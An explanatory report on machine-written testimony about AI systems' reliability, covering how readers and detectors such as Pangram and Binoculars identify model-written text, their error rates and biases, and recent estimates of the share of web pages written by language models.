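# Machine-written testimony about how trustworthy AI systems are

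## What is machine-written testimony about AI, and why might it matter?

Machine-written testimony about AI is text from a language model that readers take as someone's word on how well an AI system works. Testimony is a statement that someone presents as knowledge or experience and that other people rely on without checking it themselves, such as a customer's review of a chatbot or a newspaper's account of an AI system's mistake. Text is machine-written if a language model generated or substantially rewrote it, whether or not it is true and whether or not anyone discloses its origin. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text.

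In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suspected that he was reading machine-written testimony about AI. He was looking at posts praising Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, on a Reddit forum for users of Claude Code, a competing tool from Anthropic. So many users had announced a switch to Codex that one joked about whether anyone could switch without posting about it, according to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'* reproduces. "I assume it's all fake/bots," Altman wrote on X, in a post that Lake (2025), in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*, quotes at length. (A bot is an account that software runs.) He assumed this even though he knew that Codex was growing strongly and that the trend in the posts was real.

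Altman went on to list causes. He wrote that real people have picked up the verbal habits of language models, that people who spend much of their time online drift together in their opinions, and that talk about AI swings between doom and triumph. He also said that platforms push for engagement and that the way they pay creators adds to the pressure. He wrote that other companies had "astroturfed" OpenAI, which made him quick to suspect it again, and he ended the list with "probably some bots". Astroturfing is an organised campaign made to look like the independent opinion of many ordinary people. Altman did not name the companies.

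Most of these causes don't require a machine author. Some research supports the idea that people pick up verbal habits from models. Lake describes work at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin that found a surge in words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", in the 18 months after its release. That research covers emails, essays, videos and podcasts in general, not talk about AI. Still, if people now write like the models, stilted wording in a post about Codex is weak evidence that a machine wrote it. Altman could at least compare the posts with what he knew of his company's growth, while ordinary readers of the forum had only the posts to judge by.

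### Why people learn about reliability from others

An AI system's reliability is how often it correctly and safely does what its users depend on it to do. This is hard for a single user to measure. Suppose that a system makes a serious mistake on one task in 200, independently each time. Someone who gives it 50 tasks has a 78% chance of seeing no serious mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200, they would need to see about 600 tasks in a row without a serious mistake. The rare cases can also be the ones that matter. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are benign and some are catastrophic, a difference that average accuracy does not capture.

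One success also doesn't mean that a system will succeed again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two sets of tasks, one in general research and one in customer service, and ran every task five times. To measure consistency, they took the share *p* of runs in which a model succeeded at a task, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the result over all tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, while a model that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including those from 2026. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people use agents for, but the results are still a strong reason not to judge a system by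 one or two tries.

Results also depend on who is asking and for what. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", which means judging a model by informally trying it on one's own tasks. They rewrote standard programming problems to suit different kinds of users, then had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For an imagined beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model in 3% of comparisons on one set of original problems and in 77% on the rewritten versions. Because the judges were machines and the users were invented, the size of the difference may not be the same for real people. Still, an expert's honest review may be of little use to a novice.

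Then the system changes. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic at first implied that the users were largely to blame, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports, though the company rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three changes:

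- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had sat idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

Because each change reached different users at different times, the early complaints looked much like normal variation, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the faults at first. The software developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Users' testimony about AI had revealed faults that the company's tests missed, and Anthropic thanked those who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

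A controlled test would be better than an impression, but few users can run one, and even specialists find it difficult. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Yet the developers thought AI had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) stresses in *METR's developer productivity research*. The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR began a new trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and believes that AI now probably does save such developers time. It could not determine how much, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

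### Where people look instead

Many people have no experience of their own to draw on when judging chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and about half reported using chatbots, according to the takeaways in the Social Science Research Council's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The other half know chatbots mainly at second hand but still have opinions about them. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of the people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, and the figure for Gemini was 60%.

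They can consult product reviews, forums and videos, the press, colleagues and friends, published surveys, and chatbots themselves. Jobs for the Future's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) asked more than 3,000 Americans where they seek information about AI. Social media came first with 31%, then news articles with 27% and friends and family with 21%. Only 9% named employers. The survey deliberately over-sampled some groups, including people without a four-year degree, and asked about information on AI in general, not about reliability. When Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked how they learn, 54% combined AI with search, forums and other online resources, and only 1% used AI alone. A language model can write for any of these channels, and a colleague's advice may repeat a post that a model wrote.

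In the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who read or wrote about AI coding tools online (*It would work for me too*, 2022). One decided to try GitHub Copilot after watching a stranger use it on YouTube. Another read that Tabnine had written 20% to 30% of the code in a file, was disappointed to find that it mostly completed single lines, and stopped using it. The developers most trusted posts that had vivid detail, a realistic project, both successes and failures, and enough about the set-up for a reader to repeat the trial. A language model can now write a post with all of these features without having used the tool, although a reader who repeats the trial will find out whether the tool performs as described.

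It is less clear how much testimony matters once people have used an AI system themselves. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found a weak correlation (0.23) between university students' overall trust in ChatGPT and its perceived reputation, which disappeared after accounting for other factors, such as perceived expertise. Testimony may therefore matter most before people first use a system, and when it concerns failures too rare for any one user to encounter.

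### Four properties that "fake" runs together

A post that seems fake may be machine-written, false, paid for, or from a concealed source. Any of these can be true without the others.

A hypothetical nurse uses dictation software that keeps mishearing drug names. The nurse writes rough notes, has a language model turn them into a readable review, checks the result, and adds a line saying that a model helped with the wording. The review is machine-written, but it is true, unpaid and open about its origin. Something similar happens in journalism. The German technology site heise covered the Altman episode in an English article, *Sam Altman*, which carries a note that the text was translated "with technical assistance" and that editors reviewed it, though the note does not name a language model.

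The developers in METR's first trial gave testimony that was only false. They were human, they gave their names to the researchers, and METR paid them for their time and not for a verdict, but they were wrong about their own speed. Hypothetical cases can illustrate the remaining two properties. If a software company pays a consultant to test its chatbot, and the consultant writes up accurate results by hand, signs the report and states the fee, the report is paid for but has none of the other properties. If an engineer who fears dismissal uses an anonymous account to describe a real fault in an employer's product, unpaid and in the engineer's own words, only the origin is concealed. If the engineer posed as a satisfied customer of a competitor, the account would be a sockpuppet, which is an account run under a false identity to hide who is speaking.

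The nurse's case is harder to judge without the line disclosing that a model chose the words. Readers would still be relying on the right person's experience, which is what a review is for. Concealment does more damage when it hides who is speaking or who stands to gain, as in astroturfing. But people can write every word of an astroturfing campaign, and its claims about the product may even be true.

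The four properties also require different evidence. Software can estimate whether a model wrote a text, but only testing the AI system it describes can show whether the text is right. Evidence of payment comes from contracts and admissions, and evidence of false identities comes from account records. A count of machine-written posts on a forum therefore doesn't show how many of them mislead anyone.

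### Terms for counting and for tracing

A detector is software that estimates whether a text was written by a language model. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Prevalence is the true share of texts in a collection that are machine-written. If 100 of 1,000 reviews are machine-written, prevalence is 10%. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 90 of the machine-written reviews and 45 of the 900 human-written ones. The flagged share would be 13.5%, which is higher than the prevalence, and people would have written a third of the flagged reviews. If only 10 of the 1,000 reviews were machine-written, people would have written about 85% of the flagged ones.

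Text reaches a chatbot mainly through pretraining and retrieval. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Much of that text can come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that researchers also use to study the web. In retrieval, a chatbot fetches web pages when someone asks a question and uses them in its answer. Answer engine optimization means placing content online so that chatbots and AI search will repeat it. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones.

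### What a worrying conclusion needs

The worry is that machine-written testimony is distorting what people believe about how reliable AI is, and will distort what later models say about it. This worry depends on six claims.

1. The text is common in the places where people look. A large total would matter little if most of it sat on pages that nobody reads.
2. It concerns AI. Machine-written reviews of hotels are no evidence about machine-written reviews of chatbots.
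3. It is slanted. Scattered errors partly cancel out across many posts, but a shared lean toward praise or alarm does not.
4. Readers cannot discount it, either because they do not recognise it or because they cannot tell how far to adjust.
5. It changes beliefs, and by enough to affect which systems people use and how closely they check the results.
6. It reaches later models, through pretraining or retrieval, and alters their answers.

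Evidence for one of the six claims does not establish the others, so each needs its own test. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give all six together only about 26%. In practice they are not independent, and some harms can occur when only some of the claims are true. For example, planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval even if no person reads the original page. Readers who come to assume, as Altman did, that everything is fake will also dismiss true reports, including complaints like those about Claude Code, even if machines wrote little of the text.

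## Can readers or software tell machine-written text from human text?

Most readers cannot tell a short machine-written review from a human one. People who regularly use language models for writing work can tell the difference in longer articles, and the best commercial detectors rarely misjudge English passages of a few hundred words. Accuracy falls for short comments, for many other languages, and for text that a person and a model wrote together. This research covers machine-written text in general, mostly reviews of household goods, news articles, essays and web pages, so it applies to testimony about AI only by analogy.

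### Readers and short reviews

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that used the same 50 product reviews. Half were real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half. Its instructions, which the researchers based on patterns in thousands of real reviews, asked for casual language and occasional mistakes, among other things.

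In the first study, 288 adults in the United Kingdom judged all 50 reviews. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the machine-written ones, because they judged most reviews to be real. Neither confidence nor familiarity with language models was related to accuracy. Accuracy rose slowly over the first 35 reviews and then levelled off at about 51.5%.

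The second study gave the same task to seven language models, three times each. None scored above 50%, and together they caught about 9% of the machine-written reviews. Grok-3 labeled every review real, and o1 caught about 1% of its own reviews. These were leading models in March 2025, and the result is now dated. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that newer models can tell from a single document whether a person or a model wrote it, with few false positives, though a 40-word review is probably a harder test.

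The third study examined what made reviews hard to judge. Participants were more likely to call a review machine-written if it had a higher star rating, whether it was real or not. The correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.72 for real reviews and 0.75 for machine-written ones. Participants therefore identified positive machine-written reviews fairly well, but they also mistook positive real reviews for machine-written ones and negative machine-written reviews for real ones. The language models relied more on length and tended to classify long reviews as real.

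The exact size of these correlations is uncertain because they rest on 25 reviews of each kind and one model wrote all the fakes. Altman's suspicion of the posts praising Codex fits the pattern. If readers treat reviews of chatbots as they treat reviews of kitchen goods, a machine-written attack on a competitor's product would pass as human-written more easily than machine-written praise for one's own.

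### Why some readers do much better

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed 300 English nonfiction articles, half of them machine-written, to five people who often use language models for writing and editing. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Four other people, who never used models or used them only for tasks other than writing, did little better than chance on the first 60 articles, catching 57% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones.

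The researchers looked for good judges. After one of their first five recruits did almost perfectly, they hired four more people with a similar background. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled readers exist, but not that they are common.

Length explains part of the difference between the two studies. The articles ran to as many as 1,000 words, while the real Amazon reviews averaged 36 words and the machine-written ones 66. The skilled readers said they looked for overused words, repeated sentence patterns, quotations that all sounded alike and a lack of surprises. A three-sentence review has little room for any of these. The readers also knew that people make more grammatical errors than models do, but Meng and colleagues weakened that clue by asking o1 to include mistakes.

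Practice matters too, although Meng and colleagues found no benefit from familiarity with language models. The poor judges in the study by Russell and colleagues included people who used models, but not for writing. Reading and correcting a lot of model prose seems to help, and a general question about familiarity does not measure that. The skill can also go out of date. One of the five skilled readers identified every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a model released during the study, after mistaking its informal style for a human one.

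Majority voting helps much more when the individual judges are already accurate. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. If each is right 50.8% of the time, the majority is right only 51.5% of the time. Voting can also make a shared bias worse. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members judge together whether images and videos are AI-generated. Elmas (2026) found in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* that the forum was right 72% of the time, but it mistook 55 real items for AI-generated ones and missed 24 that were AI-generated. Its members also became more likely to reject real items over the year. Similarly, a vote among readers who all distrust praise would reject genuine praise more consistently than any one of them.

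### How detectors work

A detector can use only a text's wording unless the model's developer has hidden a statistical signal, called a watermark, in the output. There are two main kinds of detector.

Statistical detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text's wording is, because models write by choosing likely next words and so tend to produce more predictable text than people do. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns each word a high probability. But perplexity also depends on the subject, so it can be high for a model's answer to a strange question and may be low for a person's account of a routine event.

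Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars correct for this in different ways. At each point in a text, Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual word with the probabilities of the words a model would likely have chosen there. It flags the text if the actual words are, on the whole, unusually probable by comparison. Binoculars uses two similar models. It divides the text's perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how improbable the other model's predictions for the same text are under the first model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, because human wording is usually harder for the model to predict.

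A trained classifier learns from texts that its developers have labelled as human or machine-written. Pangram, a commercial product, is the best known in recent research. The *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) describes how it is trained. Pangram's developers pair human documents with machine-written "mirrors" on the same subjects, so that the classifier cannot just learn which subjects models write about. After a first round of training, they search for texts that the classifier gets wrong and train it again on those. Open Pangram, a free classifier from the same company, is built on a small Llama model and sorts English text into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated.

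The two kinds of detector make different mistakes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Binoculars and Open Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-written. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Agreement between them is therefore much stronger evidence than a flag from one alone. A second detector from the same company adds less evidence, since Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 4 tend to miss the same machine-written texts.

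### How often detectors are wrong

Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and one open-source detector. According to Chicago Booth, the texts ranged from passages of under 50 words to novel excerpts of about 1,000. BFI's summary of their paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that Pangram had error rates near zero, while the open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text as machine-written. The Decoder reports that on reviews of 80 to 130 words, Pangram's error rates were mostly below 1%, though it missed 2% of the restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPTZero and Originality.ai did well on longer texts but struggled with very short ones.

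In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder. Each detector missed at most 0.7% of the passages that models wrote from simple prompts. A detector that flags none of 495 human passages could still wrongly flag up to about 0.6% of human text overall. Deliberate evasion makes machine-written text harder to detect, by amounts that vary widely between detectors.

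Pangram's own figures are better still. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.004% and a miss rate of 0.34%. Independent tests support the false-positive rate better than the miss rate. Visokay and colleagues, who received free research credits from the company, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. But it caught only about 87% of the English machine-written texts in RAID, a benchmark that consists largely of output from 2023 models. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that the newer Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of machine-written texts, with no false positives.

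Free detectors do worse on the open web. Visokay and colleagues set Binoculars and Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in benchmarks. On real English pages from before 2022, the false-positive rates were several times higher and depended on length:

| Length of page | Binoculars | Open Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 900 characters | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 3.4% | 2.2% |
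| 1,800 characters or more | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| All lengths | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Open Pangram also flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates, rather than the writing, caused many of its false alarms. Each detector caught about 72% of the English machine-written texts in RAID.

Five hundred characters is about 80 words, and many comments and reviews are shorter. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains why short texts are a problem for statistical detectors, which average a score over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. In a short text, the average varies more by chance, so a threshold that suits long texts can flag too many human texts. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts, the detector Binoculars flagged 29.4% of human passages at a length of ten. Some other scores drift the opposite way on short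 texts, so detectors that use them wrongly flag fewer human texts but miss more machine-written ones. The length a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average human and machine scores. If models come to write more like people and the gap halves, the detector needs texts four times as long.

Most detectors are weaker outside English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of machine-written texts in eight other languages, Open Pangram 36% and Binoculars 15%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a detector on Kazakh text. At its default threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. Training it on shorter texts and setting a separate threshold for each length cut this to 1.3%, but it then caught only 67% of machine-written excerpts of that length.

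The kind of writing can affect a detector's accuracy even more than the model that produced the text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested a Russian detector by leaving one group of texts at a time out of its training data. The detector wrongly flagged 2.6% of human texts when trained without the output of OpenAI's models, but 31% of human-written pages meant to rank well in search engines when trained without pages of that kind. Anyone who wants to use a detector on reviews of AI tools should therefore first test it on known human-written reviews of such tools, such as those from before 2022.

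### Is there a limit to detection?

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved an upper limit on how well any detector can do:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much human and machine-written text differ. For any set of possible texts, such as all reviews containing the word "delve", a person and a model each have some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

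The formula follows from two limits on a detector's sensitivity. Sensitivity can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, because the texts that the detector flags are themselves a set, and it cannot exceed 1. The formula is the area under the line that plots the highest sensitivity these limits allow against the false-positive rate.

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Given one machine-written text and one human text, even the best possible detector would then pick out the machine-written one only about two times in three. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it could catch at most 21% of machine-written ones.

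The formula does not show that TV is small. Visokay and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.939 for Open Pangram on RAID, which is possible only if TV was at least 0.65 for those texts. The concern is that training models to imitate people more closely could lower TV in the future.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit applies to one text at a time. Unless human and machine-written text are exactly alike, a detector given enough independent samples from the same source can tell which kind they are. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of human posts, and the posts are otherwise alike, so TV is 0.2. Judging one post by this feature is right 60% of the time. Judging an account by whether most of its posts have the feature is right about 75% of the time with 11 posts and 98% with 101.

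The reply helps most with accounts that post often, and less on a review site where each account posts once, because nobody knows which reviews came from the same source. It also requires the samples to be independent and to all come from one source. The second condition fails if a person writes some of an account's posts and a model writes the others.

### What a flag means when machine-written text is rare

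False alarms make up a larger share of flags when machine-written text is rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, or when texts are short. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 long reviews, 5% are machine-written. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 450 of the 500 machine-written reviews and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so 83% of the flagged reviews would be machine-written.

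Now suppose the texts are short comments, for which the detector's sensitivity is 60% and its false-positive rate is 5%. The detector flags 300 machine-written comments and 475 human ones. Only 39% of the flagged comments are machine-written, so a moderator who deleted all of them would remove more human comments than machine-written ones.

Researchers who know a detector's false positive and false negative rates can correct an estimate of how many comments are machine-written, but the correction does not show which ones are. Judging a single comment requires other evidence, such as the account's other posts or the result from a second detector of a different kind.

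### Text that a person and a model wrote together

The texts discussed so far each had one author, but many real texts are written by a person and a model together. Whether a detector is right about such a text depends on what people want it to flag. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) asked 99 people to write essays and scientific texts in an editor that recorded which words came from a language model. About three quarters of the texts were joint work. On average, half the words in a text came from a model, and the author switched between human and model 23 times.

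Dycke and colleagues first counted a text as AI-generated if a model wrote at least half of it. The eight open detectors wrongly flagged between 60% and 100% of the texts below that threshold, while GPTZero wrongly flagged 12% and Pangram 16%. Some of these texts were partly written by AI, so not every false positive involved a writer who had used no AI.

Even the same method can give opposite results. Dycke and colleagues ran Binoculars with a small Gemma model, and it flagged all of the mostly human texts. Visokay and colleagues ran it with a Falcon model and their own threshold on texts from the same collection, and it flagged only 34% of those that a person and a model had written together. A report that Binoculars flagged a text therefore means little unless it also gives the model and threshold used.

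Some researchers now try to measure how much of a text AI has changed. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates, word by word, how much of a text AI edited and how heavily, and multiplies the two to get an overall score. A light polish of a whole review and a complete rewrite of one paragraph can get similar overall scores, but their word-level estimates differ. AI editing is harder to recognise than AI writing, however. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found a stable style in text that models wrote from scratch but not in human text that they edited. Certain words still stood out in the edited text, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common there as in human writing.

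None of these tools can measure whose experience a text reports. The nurse who had a model turn rough notes into a review of dictation software supplied all the facts, so a detector that flagged the review would be right only about the wording. Dycke and colleagues tested detectors by a standard closer to what readers might care about, which allowed AI sentences if the writer had only asked the model to polish the language. GPTZero and Pangram did worst by this standard, though they were the best detectors by most of the others.

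### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that several popular detectors were more likely to wrongly flag text by non-native speakers of English as machine-written. This is probably because people writing in a second language often use common words and familiar phrases, which gives their text the low perplexity that statistical detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), an exploratory case study, gives a similar explanation for academic prose, in which second-language writers rely on recurring expressions. Turnitin replied to Liang and colleagues that its detector showed a significant difference only for texts under 300 words, but that could still affect people who post short reviews and comments.

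The evidence on autistic writers is weaker. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. A detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, so that length could not explain the difference, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

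Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic, and some of the newer posts may have been machine-written. They also used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a model several generations older than ChatGPT. Their result is a reason to test current detectors for the same bias, but it does not show that Pangram or GPTZero has it.

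## How much of the web is machine-written?

About a quarter of web pages with at least 80 or so words contained machine-written text in August 2026, according to the largest count so far. Among new English articles, the share is about half. Both figures are far below a forecast by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). These counts cover machine-written text in general, with no separate figure for text about AI.

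### The largest count

Visokay and colleagues tested detectors in order to survey 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains. They took the pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, made between January 2019 and August 2026. A page qualified if software could extract at least 500 characters of main text, excluding menus and login forms. About 58% of captured pages qualified.

A simple random sample would contain few pages from the best-known sites. The researchers therefore ranked domains by PageRank, a score that is high when many other high-scoring domains link to a domain, and sampled from each of six tiers. They ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page with English text, then corrected the results in three steps:

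1. They estimated false-positive rates from the 30 snapshots made before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. The rates could differ by language, length, type of domain and tier.
2. They estimated sensitivity from collections of labelled texts, separately for English and for all other languages together.
3. They fitted a Bayesian model, which works out what combinations of prevalence and detector error would best explain the flags, and weighted the results by how many pages of each kind Common Crawl holds. The model lets each detector's error rates change once, after 2021, because newer text may be easier or harder to recognise.

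The estimate for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. If the model's assumptions hold, the true share has a 95% chance of lying in that range. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varied widely between kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share with machine-written text, August 2026 |
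|---|---|
| Most central tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least central tier of domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 50 to 149 words | 15.2% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |

The most central tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two least central tiers are mostly small businesses, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville, local organisations and personal sites. Those two tiers hold about 70% of the pages and accounted for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021.

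A count of pages therefore overstates how often people come across this text. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the most central tier, which holds only about 4% of the pages. Weighting the tiers by the time spent on each would lower the overall share to between 16% and 21%. This is only a rough guide, because real readers also use search engines and bookmarks.

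The credible interval is narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. Visokay and colleagues refitted the model in 16 other ways. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every version that allowed detector error to change after 2021 and prevalence to change over time. Without the change in detector error, it was 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, they let error rates change gradually instead of once. This version fitted about as well but gave a final share anywhere from 9% to 22%. A rise in flags after 2021 can mean more machine-written text or more false alarms, and it is impossible to tell which from the flags alone.

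In the latest snapshots, the second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the 24% figure depends mainly on Open Pangram. Many of Open Pangram's flags may be wrong, or Binoculars may miss text from recent models. A study of whole websites provides good evidence for the second explanation.

### Counting whole sites

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified sites instead of pages. It ran Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. A site counted as machine-written only if a language model had written most of its informational prose, and human text polished by a model did not count. Combining pages made false alarms rare, and the classifier mislabeled only about 0.12% of sites from 2014.

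Of 117,069 English-language sites that Common Crawl archived between 2020 and July 2026, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. The share among new sites, dated by their earliest archived page in the sample, rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and was 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. The recent dip may be an artefact, because the classifier, Binoculars, missed all 67 sites that the researchers made with the website builder Wix in September 2026, and every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The figures for recent sites are therefore lower bounds. In a small test with 660 pages from the new Wix sites and 660 written by people, the commercial Pangram detector classified every page correctly, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

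The count can also miss sites that have only partly switched to machine writing. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had clearly more machine-like scores afterwards. Shuffling the dates at random produced such a change at only about 1% of sites.

He and Govindan also studied what people find when they search, by putting 10,000 how-to questions to Bing between February and August 2025. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 44% of the questions had at least one such site among the first ten results. These sites ranked almost as high as the others. Graphite, a marketing agency, reports that machine-written articles mostly do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, so how much machine-written text people find may depend on the search engine and on whether one counts sites or articles.

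### New pages and old ones

A snapshot of the web covers everything online at one moment, including pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT. Most pages are not new, so the share of machine-written text is much lower in a snapshot than in a count of new pages.

For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 snapshot, it flagged 10% of all pages and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release. The 35% describes only pages that carry a publication date, which make up 10% to 15% of pages according to Pew's methodology and are not a random subset of the web. The two figures therefore can't be reliably combined to estimate what share of all pages are newer than ChatGPT,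 which would come out at about a quarter if the detector flagged 1% of older pages.

The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), which counted only articles. It examined 55,400 English articles and lists of at least 100 words from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The share of new articles that were primarily machine-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It then stayed near 50% for five quarters, ending at 49.9% in early 2026.

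Graphite measured low error rates on its own data. Pangram flagged 1.8% of the articles dated before ChatGPT, whereas Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the pre-2022 pages in the tests by Visokay and colleagues. Different versions of the detector may explain the gap. People may also have rewritten some old articles with AI and kept the original date, in which case those flags were correct.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl. They took 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one page per site, and used the earliest archived copy of each page. They ran the detector Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph of each English page, if it had at least 100 words. By the first half of 2025, the detector classified about 35% of the pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The samples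 contain pages that were new to the archive, which can include older pages it had only just captured.

### Why the figures differ

The five studies measured different things:

| Study | What it counted | Latest period | Detector | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages in all languages, 500 characters or more | August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 24%, corrected |
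| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10%, uncorrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35%, uncorrected |
| Graphite | New English articles, 100 words or more | January to March 2026 | Average of three commercial detectors | 50%, uncorrected |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | First half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | 35%, uncorrected |
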